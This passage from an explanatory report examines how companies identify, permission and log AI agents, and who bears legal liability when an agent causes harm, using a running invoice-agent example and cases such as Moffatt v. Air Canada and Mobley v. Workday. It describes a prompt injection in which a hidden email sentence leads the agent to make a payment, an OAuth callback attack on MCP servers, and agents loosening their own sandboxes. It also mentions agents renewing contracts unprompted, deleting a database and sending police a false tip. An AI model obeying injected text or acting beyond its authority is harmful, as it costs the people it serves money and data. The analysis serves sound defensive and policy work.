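| Who is its named owner? | A sponsor (required) and a technical owner (optional) | The agent's owner, at first its creator | No owner among AWS's examples of identity data | No owner in Google's overview | In effect, the developer |
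| Whose credentials does it use? | Tokens for the agent or for a user | The user's, the builder's or a shared account's | The agent's role, or a token naming user and agent | The agent's certificate, or a user's token | The developer's, where the sandbox allows |
| Where can the company block actions? | At sign-in and at the receiving system | At each app action, through approvals and constraints | At the receiving system | At the receiving system and an optional gateway | In the sandbox and at approval prompts |
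| What do the logs show? | Sign-ins and directory changes, with a label for agents | Runs, app calls, memory use and changes to the agent | Both names can reach the receiving system | Agent and user, when it acts for a user | Codex activity, though other systems record the developer |
| What protects its prompt, memory and tools? | Advice to use a fixed list of tools | Editing rights, version history and separate memories | A vault for credentials | Hidden credentials, a tool registry and traffic inspection | Plugin review and centrally managed settings |

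The suppliers' documentation shows what a customer can set up, which may be well ahead of what most customers have done.

Identity services establish which agent is making a request but have little information about the request's purpose. Microsoft's sign-in policies can block a high-risk agent entirely. But once an invoice agent has signed in to a payment system, only that system can distinguish a renewal from an ordinary bill.

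OpenAI's controls apply more directly to an agent's individual actions. By default, a workspace agent asks for approval before it changes anything in a connected app, though its builder can turn this off. The builder can also restrict particular actions, for example by allowing emails only to one domain. These restrictions cover what the agent requests but not the data it receives. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that is barred from searching a mailbox for the word "confidential" but can still receive an email containing it through a permitted search. The reseller's hidden sentence could reach the invoice agent in the same way.

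### Microsoft's "first-class principal"

In July 2026, Microsoft advised companies to treat every agent as a "first-class principal". Each agent should have its own identity, a named owner, a written purpose, narrow roles and a list of approved tools. Extra permissions granted for a task should expire when the task ends. A system that receives an agent's request should check it again rather than rely on checks by the software that coordinates the agent.

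Microsoft recommends analysing an agent's permissions together because they tend to grow over time. In one of its examples, a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because it only has to find problems. The team later wants the agent to fix them as well, and adds write access without redesigning the role. In another example, an agent has access to email, files, support tickets and code. Each connection looks harmless alone, but together they let the agent combine information and take actions that nobody authorized as a whole.

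Microsoft Entra enforces part of this advice by requiring every agent identity to have at least one sponsor, which the other identity services appear to leave to the customer. The sponsor is accountable for the agent's purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. A sponsor can disable the agent but cannot change its technical settings.

A company can meet this requirement without anyone thinking much about the agent. If an employee creates an agent through an application and doesn't name a sponsor, Entra usually makes that employee the sponsor. A group can also be a sponsor, which gives every member the role but may leave nobody feeling responsible. When a sponsor leaves, the company can have Entra transfer the role automatically. This prevents orphaned agents, but the new sponsor may never have used the agent. The sponsor and the delegator can also be different people. A finance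 manager could sponsor the invoice agent and know nothing about the clerk's request that led to the renewal.

Microsoft's agents have separate names but not separate credentials. A template called a blueprint holds the credentials and uses them to get tokens for every agent created from it. This lets an administrator apply a sign-in policy to all those agents at once. But Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a security perspective* (2026) points out that anyone who steals the blueprint's credentials may be able to act as any of them.

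A thief who stole one blueprint's credentials could put many agents at risk. According to Microsoft's FAQ, outside management platforms that create agents under their own permissions are limited to 250 per blueprint, and Microsoft's own platforms are exempt. Microsoft warned in July that sharing secrets among agents erases accountability. Blueprints avoid this in normal use because each token identifies one agent, but the thief could create log entries in many agents' names. A company could limit the damage by giving an agent that moves money its own blueprint.

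The logs also distinguish agents less clearly than the separate names suggest. Microsoft's audit log has a field that marks agents, although their activity still appears under the older categories for applications and users. But the FAQ says that audit logs don't distinguish agents by default. It also says that the activity log for Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach mail and files, doesn't separate agents from other applications and users. If the invoice agent read the reseller's email through Graph, an investigator would have to match the Graph log entry with the sign-in log to learn that an agent had read it.

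### Names and tokens at Amazon and Google

Amazon's AgentCore Identity service can name both the user and the agent in the token that the receiving system gets. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) announced this feature in April. It uses the kind of exchange described earlier, and each token works only for a specific outside service and has narrower permissions than the original token.

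Amazon also stores credentials in a vault, which releases each one only to the combination of agent and user that obtained it, according to AWS's *Identity terminology*. If the clerk and a trainee both use the invoice agent, the agent cannot take the clerk's payment token from the vault while working for the trainee, even if an email causes the model to try.

An agent may act under different identities within a single task. AWS's security blog gives the example of an agent that searches internal documents under its own role, with a filter on the results, and exchanges the user's token to reach an outside service. If the filter is wrong, the agent might become a confused deputy, using its own access to show a trainee documents that only a finance manager should see.

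Amazon customers can also call an agent without the user's token. In *Managing credentials and secrets in agentic applications with AgentCore Identity*, heeki explains that the calling application can put a user identifier in a header, which the agent uses to get that user's tokens. Only trusted callers may do this. In the terms of Lampson and colleagues, the application is quoting the user without proof of delegation. If a bug put the clerk's identifier in the trainee's request, the trainee's task would get the clerk's authority, and the tokens would look valid.

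Google gives each agent a SPIFFE identity and a certificate that lasts 24 hours, and binds the agent's Google Cloud tokens to that certificate to guard against theft. When the agent acts for a user, the logs show both the agent and the user. If a customer also uses Google's gateway with Gemini Enterprise, the gateway decrypts the user's credential, so the agent never has it in readable form, though a hidden instruction could still make the agent use it.

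The gateway is Google's most general enforcement point. Google Cloud says it enforces access policies and inspects traffic when agents call tools. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* announces that companies can now route all agent traffic on Google Cloud through it. For complete mediation, a company would have to send every connection through the gateway and close any other route to the payment system.

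Google derives an agent's identity from the cloud resource that hosts it. If a company deletes its invoice agent and deploys an identical copy, the copy gets a new identity and none of the old permissions. But if the company installs a new model in the same resource, the agent would presumably keep its identity and permissions, so the company would have to suspend the permissions itself while it tested the new model.

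According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, an agent on Google's runtime can access its own logs and memories by default. A company running such an agent should confirm that the agent can't alter those logs before relying on them in an investigation.

### The same OpenAI agent in ChatGPT and Slack

Suppose the finance manager builds the invoice agent as an OpenAI workspace agent and makes it available in ChatGPT and a Slack channel. This is realistic, since OpenAI describes an agent that its own accounting team can use in both places to prepare parts of the month-end accounts.

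In ChatGPT, the manager can require each person to connect to the payment system with their own account. When the clerk runs the agent, the payment system applies the clerk's $10,000 limit and records the clerk's name. When a warehouse worker runs it, the payment system rejects the payment because the worker has no payment rights.

Individual logins generally don't work in Slack. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that Slack cannot pause a run while each user logs in, so agents there usually rely on shared connections or ones the builder set up. The help page is stricter and requires shared authentication for all of the agent's apps in Slack. The manager therefore connects the payment system once for everyone in the channel.

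Suppose the warehouse worker writes in the channel, "Please make sure our signing service doesn't lapse." The manager has turned off the approval requirement for payments, so the agent renews the subscription without approval. The payment system's record of the renewal depends on which account the manager connected.

| Who asks, and where | Account the payment system receives | Limit it applies | Missing from its record |
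|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk, in ChatGPT with own account | Clerk | $10,000 | Which agent made the payment |
| Worker, in Slack with the manager's account | Finance manager | The manager's limit | The worker and the agent |
| Worker, in Slack with the agent's service account | Invoice agent | $2,000 | The worker |

The model, instructions and tools can be the same in all three cases. When the agent uses the manager's account, the manager's name appears on the payment record, though the manager may have been asleep at the time.

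Deploying an agent in Slack also changes its authority. The user's own rights no longer affect what the agent can do, so everyone in the channel can use the connected account's rights through it. OpenAI warns builders about this and recommends service accounts with limited access. If a builder uses a personal account, OpenAI recommends a trusted channel containing only employees.

The company may still identify the worker from other records. OpenAI's logs cover each run, the agent's messages, its app calls and how it obtained the connection. An investigator could trace the payment to a run and then look for the Slack message that started it. But OpenAI's list of logged events doesn't include the Slack user, so the investigator may have to match the records by time, which is harder if several people made requests at the same time. OpenAI keeps exported log files for only 30 days. If the manager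 questions the renewal six weeks later and the company hasn't saved its own copies, much of this evidence may be gone.

A workspace agent's memory is also more exposed in Slack, where everyone in a channel shares it, than in ChatGPT, where OpenAI keeps it separate for each user. A false note saved during the worker's request could therefore affect the clerk's next request in the same Slack channel. Memories don't pass between Slack and ChatGPT, so the note would not affect the clerk's requests in ChatGPT.

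The manager could keep most of the convenience by giving the Slack agent a service account that can only prepare payments. The clerk would then release them from the clerk's own account, which puts a person with payment rights back into the process.

### Coding agents under a developer's account

A coding agent on a developer's computer usually runs under the developer's account. Without restrictions, it could read the developer's files, use saved keys and change anything the developer can change. A sandbox limits which files the agent's commands can reach and whether they can connect to the internet. An approval policy determines when the agent must ask the developer for permission.

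A sandbox limits the agent's actions but does not give it an identity, so if the agent uses the developer's key to send code to a shared repository, the repository records the developer as the sender. An identity service, by contrast, could put the agent's own name on a harmful command without blocking the command.

The developer, or an agent that can edit the settings, may also be able to loosen the sandbox. OpenAI therefore lets administrators set central limits on Codex's sandbox, approvals and web search, and optionally on which tool servers users may enable. These controls are separate from ChatGPT's, so developers' coding agents may still be able to use a custom tool server that their company has blocked in ChatGPT.

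Codex also supports hooks, which are scripts that run at fixed points, such as before a tool call. A company could use a hook to check for commands that touch a live database. But plugins can include their own hooks, so a malicious plugin that gets through review could use one to run code on the developer's computer. OpenAI recommends checking the commands a plugin starts, the credentials it needs and the network addresses it contacts.

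### Tool servers on the open internet

An agent's identity protects a tool only if the tool checks it. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. To look up a vendor, for example, the invoice agent's harness might send a request to an MCP server, which searches the vendor database and returns the result. The server can run on the user's machine or on a remote one. MCP's first specification did not require remote servers to authenticate callers. A revision in March 2025 made OAuth the standard way to do so.

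The study of 7,973 servers that Wei and Xiong cite measured how well operators had caught up. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for signs of MCP on Shodan and FOFA, two search engines for systems connected to the internet. They found 28,715 candidate addresses and sent each one the message that normally opens an MCP connection. The 7,973 that gave a valid reply made up the sample. Two researchers checked 100 of these at random and found that all but one were real MCP servers.

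Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication, 2,428 used OAuth, and 2,312 used fixed tokens or API keys. A token that names both the clerk and the agent adds no protection at a server that doesn't require authentication.

The 40.55% figure overstates the number of businesses at serious risk. Zhou and colleagues inspected a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one exposed a company's internal customer database, letting anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records containing names, phone numbers and addresses. The search engines also can't see servers behind company firewalls, so the figure doesn't measure the share of all MCP servers that lack authentication.

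Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each. The most common involved dynamic client registration, which lets a new program register with a server automatically. This is useful for MCP because operators can't register every user's agent by hand. When a program registers, it gives a callback address, where the server will send a one-time code after the user logs in.

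An attacker can exploit this by registering a program with their own callback address and sending the clerk a link to the genuine login page. If the clerk logs in and approves the request, the server sends the code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. The attacker can then use the server's tools under the clerk's identity. Of the 119 servers, 114 accepted any callback address, and 72 didn't show the user where the code would go. Zhou and colleagues confirmed the flaws without taking over real users' accounts, and their reports led to nine entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

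Zhou and colleagues selected those 119 servers from the 1,118 OAuth servers that advertised automatic registration. They removed 387 duplicates, 32 that didn't require authentication, 573 they couldn't test and seven that behaved abnormally. The untestable group included 316 with strict enterprise access controls, which may well have been among the better protected. The 119 are about 5% of the OAuth servers in the study, and their most common flaw was in automatic registration, the feature that qualified them for testing. The finding is strong evidence about servers that let strangers register, but it doesn't show that every OAuth server is flawed.

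OpenAI's whitepaper, published a month after the study, recommends OAuth with dynamic client registration for custom MCP connections. A server can use dynamic client registration safely if it restricts callback addresses, but few of the tested servers did. MCP's November 2025 specification already ranks another method higher, in which a program identifies itself through a document at a fixed web address.

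*Exposed by Design* (August 2026) found even less use of OAuth, with 380 of 414 internet-facing MCP servers (91.8%) lacking it. The comparable figure in the study by Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%, not 40.55%, because the 91.8% includes servers that used fixed tokens or API keys. The remaining gap may reflect how each team chose its servers. *Exposed by Design* also counted 687 tools, across a wider group of 640 servers, that advertised the ability to run operating-system commands without authentication. Anyone who could reach such a server could run commands on it without having to fool an agent.

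## Liability when an agent causes harm

Suppose the invoice agent renews the signing subscription for $400 and the signing service refuses a refund. The company's logs record the clerk, the agent and every email the agent read, but someone other than the agent still has to bear the loss, because the agent has no money of its own and nobody can sue it. Being a principal in the company's computer system means only that the system can give the agent permissions and log actions under its name.

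### Programs as instruments in law

Under section 1.04 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement* of agency law, a "person" is an individual, organisation, government or other entity that can have rights and obligations. According to the commentary, a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, and is an instrument of whoever uses it. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* compares an "electronic agent" to a typewriter, calculator or fax machine. If it malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the user is in the same position as the owner of any other faulty equipment.

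The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted. Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. The official commentary describes such an agent as a tool of the person who uses it.

UETA's drafters were thinking of programs that follow preset rules. But they foresaw that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act autonomously, and they left courts free to interpret the Act accordingly. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents still cannot be agents under the common law, although one suggestion is to treat agency as a continuum and apply more agency rules as autonomy increases.

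### Whether the renewal binds the company

If the clerk had renewed the subscription by hand, the signing service could hold the company to the contract only if the clerk had some kind of authority. Even a clerk with no permission to sign contracts has apparent authority if something the company did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the clerk is authorized.

DeMott describes two cases with opposite results. In one, a seller let a man take railcars after he emailed from an address at a company called Recovery Express, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. The court ruled that Recovery Express did not have to pay, because giving someone an email address doesn't suggest that they may buy railcars for the company. In the other, Thomas Edison's record company told its agent to offer singers payment only out of the revenue from their recitals. The agent instead hired them on the usual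 industry terms, and the company had to honour those terms because the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual limit. A signing service that receives a renewal from an existing customer's payment account is more like the singers than the railcar seller.

This inquiry is mostly unnecessary with an AI agent. If the program is the company's instrument, the renewal is the company's own act, and under section 14 the lack of human review does not invalidate it. The company may therefore find it harder to escape a contract made by its AI agent than one made by its clerk. It could argue that the renewal was a mistake, but a court would usually require more, such as proof that the signing service knew or should have known about the mistake. A routine $400 renewal would give the service little reason to suspect one.

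The result is probably the same if the reseller's hidden sentence caused the payment and the signing service knew nothing about it. The company would have to recover its $400 from the reseller. Its case against the service would be stronger if the reseller was the service's agent, since a business may be liable for fraud by people who sell on its behalf. Earning commission would not be enough to show that the reseller was an agent. In another of DeMott's cases, the court held that a sponsor who had given a website operator $8,000 was not liable for the operator's conduct, because the sponsor had no right to control what the site published.

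If a thief used the agent's payment token from another computer, the company could deny making the contract at all, because UETA attributes an electronic record to a person only if it was that person's act. A harness log with no matching request would support the denial.

The company also has contracts with the firms that supplied the model and the harness. Such contracts commonly cap the damages the supplier will pay and make the customer responsible for how it uses the product. Unless a supplier promised that the agent would resist injections or ask before signing anything, the company may have no contractual claim against that supplier.

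### Failing to secure the agent and failing to supervise it

Someone who suffers harm can also sue for negligence. They have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. A company might be careless with its agent as an asset, by failing to secure it against attackers, or as an actor, by failing to supervise it when nobody is attacking it.

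The US judge Learned Hand offered a well-known test of reasonable care in 1947. A precaution is required if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that requiring approval for new contracts would cost the company $300 a year in staff time and would prevent nearly all unauthorized ones, each of which would cost $8,000. If the chance of an attack that leads to such a contract is 3% a year, and the chance that the agent signs one unprompted is 7%, the expected loss is about

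(0.03 + 0.07) × 8,000 = $800.

The company should therefore require approval. If its threat model included only attacks, it would calculate an expected loss of $240 and might wrongly conclude that the precaution wasn't worth $300. Courts rarely have numbers this precise, but a company can make the same mistake without them if it overlooks a whole class of harm.

A company cannot sue itself, so negligence matters most when the money belongs to someone else. Suppose the company pays bills for a client and the $400 comes from the client's account. If the reseller hijacked the agent, the company might argue that the reseller's dishonesty caused the loss. That argument is weaker if the dishonesty was foreseeable, and attacks succeeded against every model in the Gray Swan competition. If the agent renewed the subscription on its own, the client would ask what the company had done to test the agent,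 limit its permissions and check its work.

The client might also sue the model's developer for negligence. It would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when no known training method prevents every prompt injection or misjudgment. US courts also often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases, and leave businesses to deal with such losses in their contracts.

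### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A Canadian tribunal has held Air Canada liable in negligence for what its website's chatbot told a customer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot said that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page that said the airline did not give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused to pay the difference.

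In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline had argued that it was not responsible for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It ruled that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt received C$812.02, including interest and fees, and Air Canada said it would comply.

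The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so the case is not a ruling on language models or hijacked agents. It is still good evidence of how a judge may react to a company that blames its own software. If the invoice agent wrongly told a supplier that the company had approved an order, and the supplier shipped the goods, the supplier could make much the same claim as Moffatt.

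### Product liability and the EU's new directive

In a product liability claim, unlike a negligence claim, the injured person has to show that the product was defective, but usually not that its maker was careless. In the US, product liability mainly covers injuries and damage to property other than the product itself, and courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. Product liability probably wouldn't cover a $400 subscription fee in either version of the renewal.

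The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over a network. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It applies to products that reach the market after that date, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. Suppliers that update their agents every few weeks may face disputes over which directive applies.

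The directive would not help the invoice company under either version of events. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used only for work, and data used for work even if the owner also uses it privately. A family may have a claim against the manufacturer if a coding agent deletes the only copies of its photographs, but a company needs a different legal route if an agent deletes its customer database, as Replit's agent did.

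For the harms it covers, the directive addresses both attacks and unprompted failures. Courts assessing whether a product is defective must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements and the effect of the product's ability to learn after release. A manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced because an outsider, such as a hacker, also contributed to the harm. Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects caused by updates they control.

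The directive also shifts the disadvantage of missing records from the claimant to the manufacturer. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume the product was defective, although the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims involving AI, but the European Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, and reports that recent incidents with agents have renewed calls for legislation. One open question is who should be liable for harm during testing, before a product is on the market.

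### Vicarious liability and the missing employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer took every reasonable precaution. If a human clerk carelessly paid $400 from a client's account, the client could recover the money from the company without showing that anyone had supervised the clerk badly.

If an AI agent makes the same payment, no employee has committed a wrong. The client has to show that the company itself was careless, or that a member of its staff was, for example by giving the agent a foolish instruction. An employer can avoid vicarious liability when an employee was on a "frolic", pursuing private purposes outside the job. DeMott explains that a malfunctioning program is not comparable to such an employee, so the company can't use that excuse for an agent.

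Treating agents as instruments makes it harder for companies to disown them, but it can leave a victim without compensation when a careful company's agent does something unexpected. This gap grows as agents replace employees, because companies are vicariously liable for fewer people. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a startup founder whose AI agents research the market, develop a prototype and prepare an investor pitch with no human oversight. It lists the difficulty of holding the founder vicariously liable as one of the obstacles if the agents do something unlawful. A court might take a simpler route and decide that running such agents without oversight was itself negligent.

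### Who would bear the $400

The money here is the company's own. Under general US principles, and assuming the contracts contain no unusual promises, the loss would probably fall as follows.

| Party | Reseller's hidden text caused the renewal | Agent renewed the subscription unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk (user) | Normally pays nothing | Normally pays nothing |
| Company (deployer) | Loses $400 unless it recovers the money from the reseller | Loses $400 |
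| Model or harness supplier (developer) | Pays only if it broke a promise about security, up to any cap | Pays only if it broke a promise about the agent's conduct, up to any cap |
| Reseller (attacker) | Owes the money if the company can prove what happened | Had no part in it |
| Signing service | Keeps the money unless it knew of the trick or answers for the reseller | Keeps the money unless it had reason to know of the mistake |

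The company loses the money first in both versions. If the reseller hijacked the agent, the company can sue it, but a lawsuit over $400 would cost far more than it could recover. For the $1 million renewal that Docusign warned about, it would be worth paying experts to rerun the task and establish the cause.

The table understates the clerk's risk. By law, an employer normally bears the losses from an employee's honest mistakes at work, but the company can still discipline or dismiss the clerk named on the delegation.

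### Mobley v. Workday

The supplier of an AI system may face more liability if the system takes over a decision that the customer used to make. Derek Mobley claims that Workday's software, which screens job applicants for employers, discriminates by race, age and disability. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday and that every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied.

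In *Mobley v. Workday* (July 2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the main claims. It held that a company can be liable under federal discrimination law as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants, and that Mobley had plausibly alleged such a delegation. The legal agent in this ruling is Workday the company, not its software.

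The judge contrasted Workday with a spreadsheet company, which takes no part in the decision when an employer uses its software to filter out every applicant over 40. According to the complaint, Workday's tools recommend some candidates and reject others.

The court was also worried about a gap in liability. It described a hypothetical supplier that secretly built a tool to reject graduates of historically black colleges. Employers using it would not know, so they would not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the supplier could not be liable as their agent, seemingly nobody would be. The court refused to let companies escape liability by saying they had handed hiring to someone else, "or here, artificial intelligence".

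The court dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday intended to discriminate and rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025, it let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the court also allowed claims under California law, and a claim that the software rejects people based on signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. Workday says that the claims are false and that its tools do not make hiring decisions.

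None of the discrimination claims has been proven. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, reports that the court will hear the request for a full class action on 9 March 2027. The collective for the age claim covers only applicants processed by Workday AI features that an employer had turned on. It excludes screening on criteria the employer chose, so the record of who changed which setting could determine who is held responsible for a rejection.

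Such evidence can be hard to get. According to Strydom, the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday's contracts prevent it from freely accessing the separate accounts that hold the data. The court also let Workday keep its bias tests of one tool confidential, because Workday's lawyers had used them to give legal advice. A company that expects its supplier's tests to prove that its invoice agent was safe could face the same problem.

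### Amazon v. Perplexity

The user may be the party that legally performs an agent's action, even when another company's servers work out each step. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon did not want such agents in its customers' accounts and sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking law. In March 2026, Amazon obtained a preliminary injunction that blocked the assistant.

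The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the injunction on 4 August. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and that the court took "whoever" to mean a person. The user opens Amazon's site in a browser on their own computer, with the assistant's help. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, but the court decided that this alone is not entering Amazon's servers. The claim under California's equivalent law failed for the same reason.

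The court concluded, without issuing a final judgment, that Amazon was unlikely to win on these claims, and it sent the case back to the lower court. It left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The Ninth Circuit's opinion described Perplexity's assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's warning that it was not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims. Perplexity might therefore still have to pay if careless design caused the assistant to buy the wrong goods. Amazon can also set rules for its customers through its terms of service.

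That leaves users exposed. In comments on McCarthy's post, blog owner Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the users themselves. He also expects courts to look closely at how much an agent's supplier helps, and thinks that beyond some undefined point the supplier could become the legally relevant actor. A company that runs its agent on a supplier's servers, instead of in a browser on its own machines, might get a different result.

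The court did not consider whether steering someone else's agent with an email counts as access. The hidden sentence gives the reseller influence over the agent, but the reseller never logs in to the company's systems. To recover its $400, the company would probably do better to sue for fraud.

Calling the software a tool did not settle which person or firm was responsible in any of the three cases. Air Canada was held responsible for a chatbot on its website. Workday may be responsible for software that its customers switched on, because Workday allegedly performed the customers' function for them. In Amazon's case, the court focused on the person who directed the browser.

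### California's AB 316 and the draft SAFE AI Act

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI cannot defend a claim by asserting that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the invoice agent spent a client's money, the company could not defend itself by arguing that the agent had acted on its own.

AB 316 keeps the dispute over liability among people and firms, but it does not determine which of them pays. The client still has to establish a claim, and the defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability and argue that others were at fault. In the hijacked version, the company could blame the reseller. In the unprompted version, the model's developer could argue that the company gave the agent a payment credential without requiring approval for new contracts.

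Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a proposed federal law, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. The bill was still a discussion draft on 4 December, with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

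Such a rule might cover the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police, which was an unintended action against a third party. The invoice company is a harder case because it chose to use the agent, so a court might not regard it as a third party. The client whose money the agent spent would have a stronger argument. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's separate proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

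### Law-following AI

Some legal scholars want the law to apply to agents directly. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents should have legal duties without the rights of a person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique of the proposal, calls this "legal actorship without legal personhood". An agent would pursue its delegator's interests only within the law, and its developers would have to build it to refuse unlawful instructions. Regulators would approve designs in advance and impose sanctions afterwards. The proposal aims to prevent "AI henchmen", agents that do whatever their delegators want regardless of the law.

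Such an agent would refuse to pay a bribe or falsify an invoice, but it might well renew the signing subscription, because an unwanted contract is not illegal. In the hijacked version, the duty would help only if the agent recognised the reseller's text as part of a fraud, and an agent that could do that reliably would not follow the text even without the duty.

Another objection in the critique is that developers may be unable to build obedience to law into a model the way they write a rule into ordinary software. Training makes some behaviour more likely, but it does not produce fixed rules that an engineer can inspect. The law also has gaps. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at the speed or scale of AI. A clerk who asks a bank to recheck a payment is a minor nuisance, but thousands of agents asking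 every second could block the bank's service.

An agent with duties but no property still could not pay damages. Its duty would instead serve as a standard for judging the developer and the company. A court could ask whether the developer had trained the agent to comply with the law and whether the company had removed a safeguard. This would give victims a clearer test of carelessness than the law offers now, which may be a better reason to adopt the proposal than any effect on the agent.

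### Counting agents and the A-corp

A duty or penalty aimed at an agent has to reach the right agent. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home user in 2030 who asks Claude to speed up the internet connection. Claude makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small open-source agents. Months later, the FBI arrives because the network has been using a defense contractor's routers. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify the copy of Claude that approved the connection.

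Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AI systems. "Thin" identity connects each action to a human principal, whom a court could hold liable. "Thick" identity divides AI systems into lasting agents with coherent goals, so that the law can reward or punish the agents themselves. Records of delegation can provide thin identity but not thick identity, because AI systems recorded under the same name may have different goals.

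If the invoice company runs ten copies of its agent and one of them renews the subscription, whether there is one agent or ten depends partly on what went wrong. If the cause is in the model they share, stopping one copy leaves nine that may do the same. If the cause is a false note in one copy's memory, stopping all ten is excessive.

Arbel and colleagues argue that penalties for people will not be enough. They compare an AI agent to a Wal-Mart employee who murders someone. The law may punish Wal-Mart if it encouraged the crime or chose its staff badly, but it also needs to deter the employee, who knows about the plan and can easily choose not to carry it out. They think people who use AI agents will often be in Wal-Mart's position, unable to know an agent's goals or watch each decision at a reasonable cost.

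Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AI systems run. It could own property, sign contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Its human owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could grant narrower permissions to other agents. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the certificate. If an A-corp handled the invoices, the signing service could check the certificate before accepting the renewal, and anyone with a complaint could find the A-corp's owner, which would solve the problem of thin identity.

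Thick identity is supposed to emerge from competition for resources. Agents need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, and they would hold these through A-corps. An AI manager would therefore have reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would lose their resources and fail. Those that survived would behave like single agents and try to avoid damages, because a fine would leave them less to spend on their goals.

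This depends on agents responding to losses as Arbel and colleagues expect. Desai and Riedl doubt that software responds to penalties as people do, and today's invoice agent gives little reason to disagree. If a court took $400 from an account the agent used, the model would stay the same, and the agent would learn of the loss only if the harness put it in the context. Agents with lasting goals and control of their own budgets might respond differently. Selection could work even if individual agents learned nothing, but people would suffer the harms that drove each bad A-corp out of business.

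A-corps also do little about hijacking. If the reseller's email fools the AI manager, the renewal will carry a valid certificate, and the A-corp will owe the money.

### Whether accountable agents let firms shift blame

Courts can hold a company responsible for what its agent did while accepting that the agent did it. Critics can still object that calling an agent accountable lets its owner shift the blame. A company could announce that its invoice agent had misbehaved, replace it and treat the matter as closed. This is a real risk, since Air Canada's defense amounted to blaming its chatbot. But the airline lost, and AB 316 now bars a similar defense in California.

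Attribution can make blame harder to shift. If the payment record names only the clerk, the company can blame the clerk. When the record also shows the agent, the clerk's task, the permissions and who approved them, an investigator can find out that the finance manager turned off approvals to save time. Arbel and colleagues similarly argue that thin identity has to exist before anyone can ask whether a particular person was careless.

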